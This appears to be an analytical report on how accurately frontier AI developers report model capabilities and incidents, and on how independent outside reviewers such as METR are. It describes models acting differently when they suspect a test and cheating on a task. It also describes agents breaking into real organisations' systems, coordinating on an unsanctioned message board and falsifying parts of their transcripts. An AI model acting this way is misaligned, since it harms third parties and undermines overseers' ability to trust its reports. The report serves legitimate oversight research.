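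In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard, which it was about to apply to its newest model, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. That may be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had reason to make this change, and outsiders could not tell from the explanation alone whether that was Anthropic's reason.

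Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, then came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind its rivals, left the promise in place and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because they think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without adding risk reports.

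Overseers benefit when developers are open about changes to their frameworks. Anthropic published its new text with a date and an explanation, so overseers could update their forecasts. OpenAI's interpretation of its framework became known only with the release it affected, and Google explained its position only when someone asked. But even an open revision removes a constraint, and whether the gain in honesty is worth losing the constraint depends on what others do with the information.

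Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Under a strict policy, the pressure Karnofsky describes leaves only a 50% chance that the company admits the crossing, but if it does, there is an 80% chance that it pauses. Under a flexible policy, the company admits the crossing 90% of the time but then pauses only 30% of the time. The strict policy therefore leads to a pause 40% of the time and the flexible one 27%, but outsiders get a warning far more often under the flexible policy. The flexible policy may well be safer if a government can act on the warning, but the strict policy is safer if nobody can.

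Events in November 2026 gave some support to Karnofsky's side. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but an official who read only the system card would have missed the more important statement, that Anthropic had met the threshold.

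Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to have security against theft by governments, which might have made the company slower to reach it. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares and faced legal liability for what it told investors, which could explain its candour just as well.

Eight days after this finding, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company, which the institute's own index had ranked first in July. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced restraints that no rule had required. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that, besides the pause in general releases described earlier, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Lotz (2026),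 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also delayed training.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost, particularly if rivals kept releasing models, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay.

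Anthropic paused some of its work nine months after dropping its promise to pause. That is better for safety than a promise it would have broken, but it is less useful for forecasting. Version 3.4 of its policy listed neither the 14-day wait nor the halt in releases among the measures for this threshold, so even an overseer who had read the policy closely could not have predicted them.

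## How far off have developers' own measurements and incident reports been?

A safety framework only works if the developer measures its models' abilities correctly and notices when they misbehave. When outsiders have checked developers' scores, their results have sometimes differed by a factor of two or more. Testers make many choices that affect a score and can reasonably make them differently, so a gap doesn't mean anyone cheated.

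### Why honest testers get different scores

A model's test score depends partly on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report about 20%, while one who allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will report about 89%. The higher figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model, as long as the attacker can tell which attempt worked. AI Lab Watch's 2025 analysis, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on AI research tasks but then allowed only one.

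Testers also choose how much computing time a model gets and build its harness, the set of tools it can use for a task. A model may fail because it lacks a tool it needs, stops too early or puts its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix these problems, so a score that includes such failures understates what the model can do.

Two testers may be using different versions of a model or test, because developers keep adjusting a model until its release and benchmark makers replace questions.

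Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how often they complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies tested either a model's abilities before safeguards were added or its behaviour afterwards, but not both.

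### Which way the incentives push

Developers have an incentive to report high scores in their marketing and low scores for dangerous abilities, which can require costly extra safeguards. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the advertised scores as "the maximum at any effort". In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their models a single attempt at the research tasks they used to judge danger. Both choices are defensible, but reporting the maximum raises scores, while allowing only one attempt lowers them. An overseer should therefore treat an advertised score as close to the most a model can do, and a score for a dangerous ability as the least it can do.

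OpenAI's launch post first listed a score of 5.5% on a hacking benchmark for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and later listed 11.5%. The company then considered going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that it did not sell. The lower score would suit customers, but overseers need the higher one because it is closer to the model's full ability.

Developers have also advertised a model that differed from the one they released. In 2025 Meta denied doing this to raise Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

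### What the checks of 2025 found

The table compares four developers' figures with other measurements of the same model. AI Lab Watch collected the first three comparisons. The fourth comes from Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Developer's figure | Other figure | Source of the other figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
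| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, part of an AI research benchmark | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR |
| Meta model, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers |
| Google DeepMind model, AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind's own recalculation |
| OpenAI's o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | Epoch AI |

The developers' figures were low on tests of dangerous abilities and high on the advertised benchmark, as you would expect from their incentives. But AI Lab Watch admits it cherry-picked its examples, so they show how large the gaps can get but not how common they are.

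Anthropic said its score for Sonnet 3.6 was "not directly comparable" to METR's, but AI Lab Watch complains that Anthropic did not explain why. The gap between the two scores was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, which scored 0.24. An official who compared METR's score for the old model with Anthropic's score for the new one would have concluded that AI was getting worse at research.

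DeepMind's figure rose because it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Meta's figure was low because of poor elicitation. Meta had concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. AI Lab Watch agrees with that conclusion, but Meta's tests didn't support it.

The o3 gap has several innocent explanations. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's research chief announced the 25% in December 2024 and said that it used "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released the following April. Candid.Technology reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff told users this version had been made cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark,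 also found the released o3 much weaker than the preview. Epoch also used a newer set of problems. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

So the 25% was probably an honest measurement of a system that nobody outside OpenAI could use. It could still mislead people about the released model, which did worse in Epoch's tests than OpenAI's smaller o3-mini and o4-mini.

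Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and that Epoch had not been clear enough about this. Crouse adds in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI owns the content. Epoch published the lower score even though this relationship might have led it to favour OpenAI.

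### Have the gaps narrowed in 2026?

The gap between developers' figures and outside measurements on advertised benchmarks has narrowed in at least one prominent case. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark. The foundation's own test gave almost the same result, 99.9%, when Astra had a particularly powerful harness. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%, still well above any other publicly released model. The remaining dispute is about which set-up matters. For dangerous abilities, it is usually the powerful one, because an attacker can build a good harness too.

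Other figures in the Astra launch changed after OpenAI published them. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had been correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. But two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card did not give the number of questions. If there were 500, the change amounts to 11 wrong answers, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. If there were 5,000, chance would almost never produce it.

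The changes look more like a switch between two methods than like chance, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell at the same time, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and both models' rates later returned to exactly their old values. OpenAI also lowered an Anthropic model's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Not every edit favoured OpenAI, since it raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark. An engineer who leads benchmark research at another company told Forlini that late changes are common, and wants developers to explain each one.

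It is much less clear whether the gaps have narrowed for dangerous abilities, because outside checks have relied heavily on the developer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to show the model's limits, though the results suggested that progress was roughly on trend. In September 2026, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

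Anthropic then wrote in its system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of AI research ability. The agreement is weak confirmation because METR had relied mostly on Anthropic's evidence. In November 2026, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but probably still unable to automate AI research fully. That judgment also relied partly on Anthropic's information. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both assessments before METR approved the final text.

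*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and urged developers to disclose more where their reporting was still limited. Independent benchmark services depend less on such reports because they test every model themselves, but they mostly measure general ability.

### When a model suspects a test

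Even a careful test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings during audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%.

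These figures come from the system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026). In it, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse when it suspected it was being evaluated, or by how much. This gap is serious because readers can't correct the results without that information.

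Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 40% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 3.4%. If its successor has the same two rates but is suspicious in 80% of tests, they will measure 1.8%. The successor would look almost twice as safe but behave no better in ordinary use.

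Independent testers face the same problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Fable 5.2, the model released alongside Mythos 5.2, to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls this work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But if the effect is real, testers would share the same error, and adding more of them would not reveal it.

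### How late the incidents came to light

Developers' incident reports should help here because they describe what models did outside planned tests. But in 2026, developers often learned of incidents months after they happened.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that asked them to break into fictional targets. The exercises ran in an outside partner's environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

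The search had missed some runs, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic said in its follow-up report of 9 September that it found these runs in August while gathering material for METR to review. Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the record before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious, although this result depends partly on Claude's judgement of the kind of mistake it makes itself.

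Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour, such as getting around a restriction to reach paid data. Some cases involved US government websites. An incident involving the Philadelphia police became public at the same time. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled out a form on a police site, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder.

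| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October |

The police learned of the tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent it. Most of that delay seems to have come from Anthropic not knowing about the tip. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, TechCrunch reported that the company took more than two months to discover it. The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which supports Anthropic's statement that the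 impact was minimal. Outsiders can't check that statement for most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had repeatedly said that they were in a simulation. After six more weeks of work, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. An official who had read only the July report would still have blamed a faulty set-up. The first explanation was more favourable to Anthropic, but the company corrected it publicly and to its own disadvantage, so the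 error looks more like haste than deception.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. When Anthropic later recreated part of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A model that suspects a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real use.

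In August, these discoveries led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models. The January break-in had already happened when Anthropic issued the lower rating in February, but nobody at the company knew about it.

Government testers have had incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It published its own report on 4 August.

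*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's, but in OpenAI's case Hugging Face had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and could have disclosed it. Still, victims will not always notice a break-in, and a developer that never searches its records will not find any to report.

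Overseers can allow for late discovery by scaling up recent incident counts. If a third of incidents normally come to light within three months, two known incidents from the past quarter suggest about six occurred. The cases from 2026 are too few to estimate that fraction, but they show that a quarter without reported incidents is weak evidence that nothing happened. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic had not reported any of these break-ins, although at least two had already taken place.

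## What did outside reviewers find when developers let them in?

Outsiders can find some of a developer's mistakes by testing its released models, but others show up only in material the company keeps private. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each showed METR some of that material. In a May 2026 review, METR rejected the argument in one section of Anthropic's February risk report but agreed with the conclusion.

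### A survey of 16 employees

The section covered the risk that AI takes over scientific research and advances weapons, or AI itself, too fast to control. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it took this as reassurance about them too.

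Test scores could no longer support the first step, because Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%.

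Eleven of the 16 employees chose that answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR considered the coarse answer options a significant problem. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

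METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well, because its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work. A larger survey would not solve that problem. The small sample was a lesser worry. If one in six of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

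The survey's wording may have nudged people toward reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. Employees who had ticked the lowest box too hastily got no chance to reconsider, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

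One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. One answer out of 16 changes little, but nobody could have found the error from the public report. Anthropic disclosed it to METR in correspondence, which is some evidence that the company was not trying to hide it.

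Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI research might speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI wrote all the code and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other fields, such as biology. METR thought this order likely but lacked the expertise to investigate it.

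### Why METR agreed anyway

METR (2026) wrote that from the report's evidence alone, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. But it had also run its own tests to estimate how long a software task Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models could complete, measured by the time a person would need. It also had early results from MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. And after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research.

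This is the clearest case so far of an outside reviewer independently estimating risk when the developer's own report was unreliable. An official who had only Anthropic's report would have had to accept a conclusion that the evidence did not support, or go without an estimate. METR set the survey aside and still judged that the risk was very low. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and some results of its internal monitoring. METR found these reassuring, but said it still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

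METR had that evidence because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and would not have had it for an unreleased model such as Model 2. The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. A month before publication, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that neither the report nor the review covered.

METR's own tests may be less useful next time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. Models still did poorly on some tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This suggests that people still had an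 important part in research, but it is difficult to turn that into a precise estimate of risk.

### Earlier reviews

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer or users. It agreed both times that the risk was low, but by March 2026 it found more of the argument weak.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
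| Risk reviewed | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| View of Anthropic's case | Evidence reasonably complete; some conclusions possibly overconfident | Evidence generally clear; several claims weak | Does not support the conclusion |
| Main objection | Model might have harmful aims that its written reasoning did not reveal | Model might behave better when it suspects a test | Survey cannot show that the risk is very low |
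| Other grounds for agreeing | Experience with earlier models; limited abilities of Opus 4 | Weeks of public use without a major incident | METR's own tests; months of public use |

For the October review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, sample data from its behaviour tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher threshold for autonomy. METR thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance.

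In March, METR (2026) pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests of the model had missed, and suspected there was more to find. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of uneventful public use. But Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, so METR's access to the company's files did not reveal it. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still true.

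Improvements in Anthropic's models are a more likely explanation for the three reviews' findings than a decline in its reports. In 2025 Anthropic could argue partly from what its models could not do, and that argument gets weaker as they improve. The May review also concerned a different risk, so the three reviews do not show that the reports were getting worse.

Reviewers can also improve a report before most people read it. In both March and May, METR published one review of the report it had received and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The updated May review lists no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because METR expected the company to correct the missing answer. METR recommends the original review to readers. The original is better for judging how reliable a developer's first drafts are, since the updated version makes the developer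 look more accurate than it was.

### A joint assessment of four companies

Most of METR's reviews each examine a single company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

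METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could publish. They had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the May review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

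However, any company could leave without the public knowing if it left before approving the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four of them have a serious problem. If two of those four leave silently, readers see a report on eight companies, two of which have the problem, and conclude that it affects 25% of companies instead of 40%. If METR could say that two had left, readers would at least know that the true share was between 20% and 40%. The pilot report names its four participants, but readers can't tell from it whether a fifth withdrew.

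Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this publicly only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers don't know how much else the companies cut. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgement, though a careful reviewer would drop weak claims anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report much less useful to a regulator deciding which one to inspect first.

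METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are better for assessing the risk of misaligned models than reviews of single models at release. That makes sense for models that a company uses internally for months before release, or never releases. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but no second edition had appeared by early December.

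### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, it let outsiders investigate what its models had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to find a way to cheat on a test of hacking ability. They were among about 1,200 agents that had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that far more agents were involved than the one or two previously thought responsible. The early accounts alone would have given the public a poor idea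 of the attack's scale.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to visit only once, but it invited them back twice and gave them more data after they noted gaps in their draft reports. They received over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked.

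OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover. That scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but an overseer cannot use it to judge how well OpenAI investigated the incident or fixed its causes.

The company could also remove non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR acknowledged that it knew during the work that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

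The investigation also gave politicians a point of comparison for other companies. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked whether the company would publish a similarly detailed report on its own break-ins, including METR's full findings.

### When Anthropic's rules require a review

METR reviewed the February report because Anthropic chose to involve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version also omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

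Once a review is compulsory, the terms are fairly strong:

- The reviewer receives a nearly complete report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.
- The reviewer may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.
- Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff.
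- Anthropic should avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with AI companies.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review even when the two conditions are not met. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic published its second risk report, covering the period to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

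METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early-warning threshold by then, contrary to what Anthropic had reported.

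Anthropic had greater doubts in private than its public report suggested. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" makes the figure sound safely below a threshold of two.

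The rule requires a review only if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model has not, nobody has to check that decision, even though an outside check would be most useful then. The trust could close this gap by requesting a review whenever a result is near the threshold.

It is unclear whether the rule applies now. Anthropic found in November that it had met the threshold, but it based that finding on its overall pace of progress and on future models. The rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that its next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, does not have to go to an outside reviewer.

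### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's closest look inside a developer was at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

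METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure about this too.

The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

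The main published measurement of progress came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. It showed a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. An overseer who saw only the 1.9 figure would not know how much the result depends on which developers' models are included.

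Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not led the work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this view and points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That reading became hard to defend once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, so access changed the estimate as well as METR's confidence in it.

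### Is a reviewer independent if the company can end its access?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them are too close socially to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR itself disclosed the social ties and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw.

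Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Compulsory audits would remove that difference.

The terms of outside reviews have varied widely even within one year. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold.

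| METR's work in 2026 | What the company provided | The company's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of February report (May) | Survey questions and other internal evidence | Could veto or redact |
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and private information | Could redact its own information or leave silently |
| OpenAI investigation (August) | Messages, transcripts and six days on site | Could redact |
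| Opus 5.5 evaluation (September) | Ten business days of model access | Could edit, with METR's final approval |
| Review of misalignment section (October) | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
| Study of research speed-up (November) | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact, with METR free to disclose this |

METR published the finding that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and later that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it denied crossing. This record suggests that METR does not merely endorse what companies tell it. Anthropic could have vetoed the first finding but did not. It had also let METR announce during the work that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if no review had been published.

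But we can't judge METR's independence only from what it published, because companies had the power to block some unfavourable work. METR also has a reason to be gentle, because although it takes no fees, it needs companies to keep letting it in. Analysts in Feng and McVay's study gave extra weight to a company's guidance when their employers wanted its business. Feng and McVay could measure this bias by comparing analysts at different firms, but too few reviewers have had access like METR's for anyone to check METR in the same way.

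A reviewer in METR's position can be honest and well informed, and an overseer has good reason to use its findings. But relying on access that a company might withdraw just as the news gets worse is risky. The damage would depend on what the reviewer could still measure. If Anthropic had ended METR's access in spring 2026, METR could still have tested Opus 4.6 and judged it incapable of automating research. If Anthropic ended that access now, METR would have no comparable way to tell how fast the company's unreleased models are improving.

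## How well can governments make their own estimates?

METR can look inside a developer only while the developer allows it. A government could require access by law, and it can afford far more testing than a non-profit. But in 2026 the American and British testing bodies had no legal right to examine models before release and relied on voluntary agreements. During that year the American body lost much of its freedom to publish, and some of the British body's ability to test was also lost.

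### The American and British testers

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was originally called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos in April.

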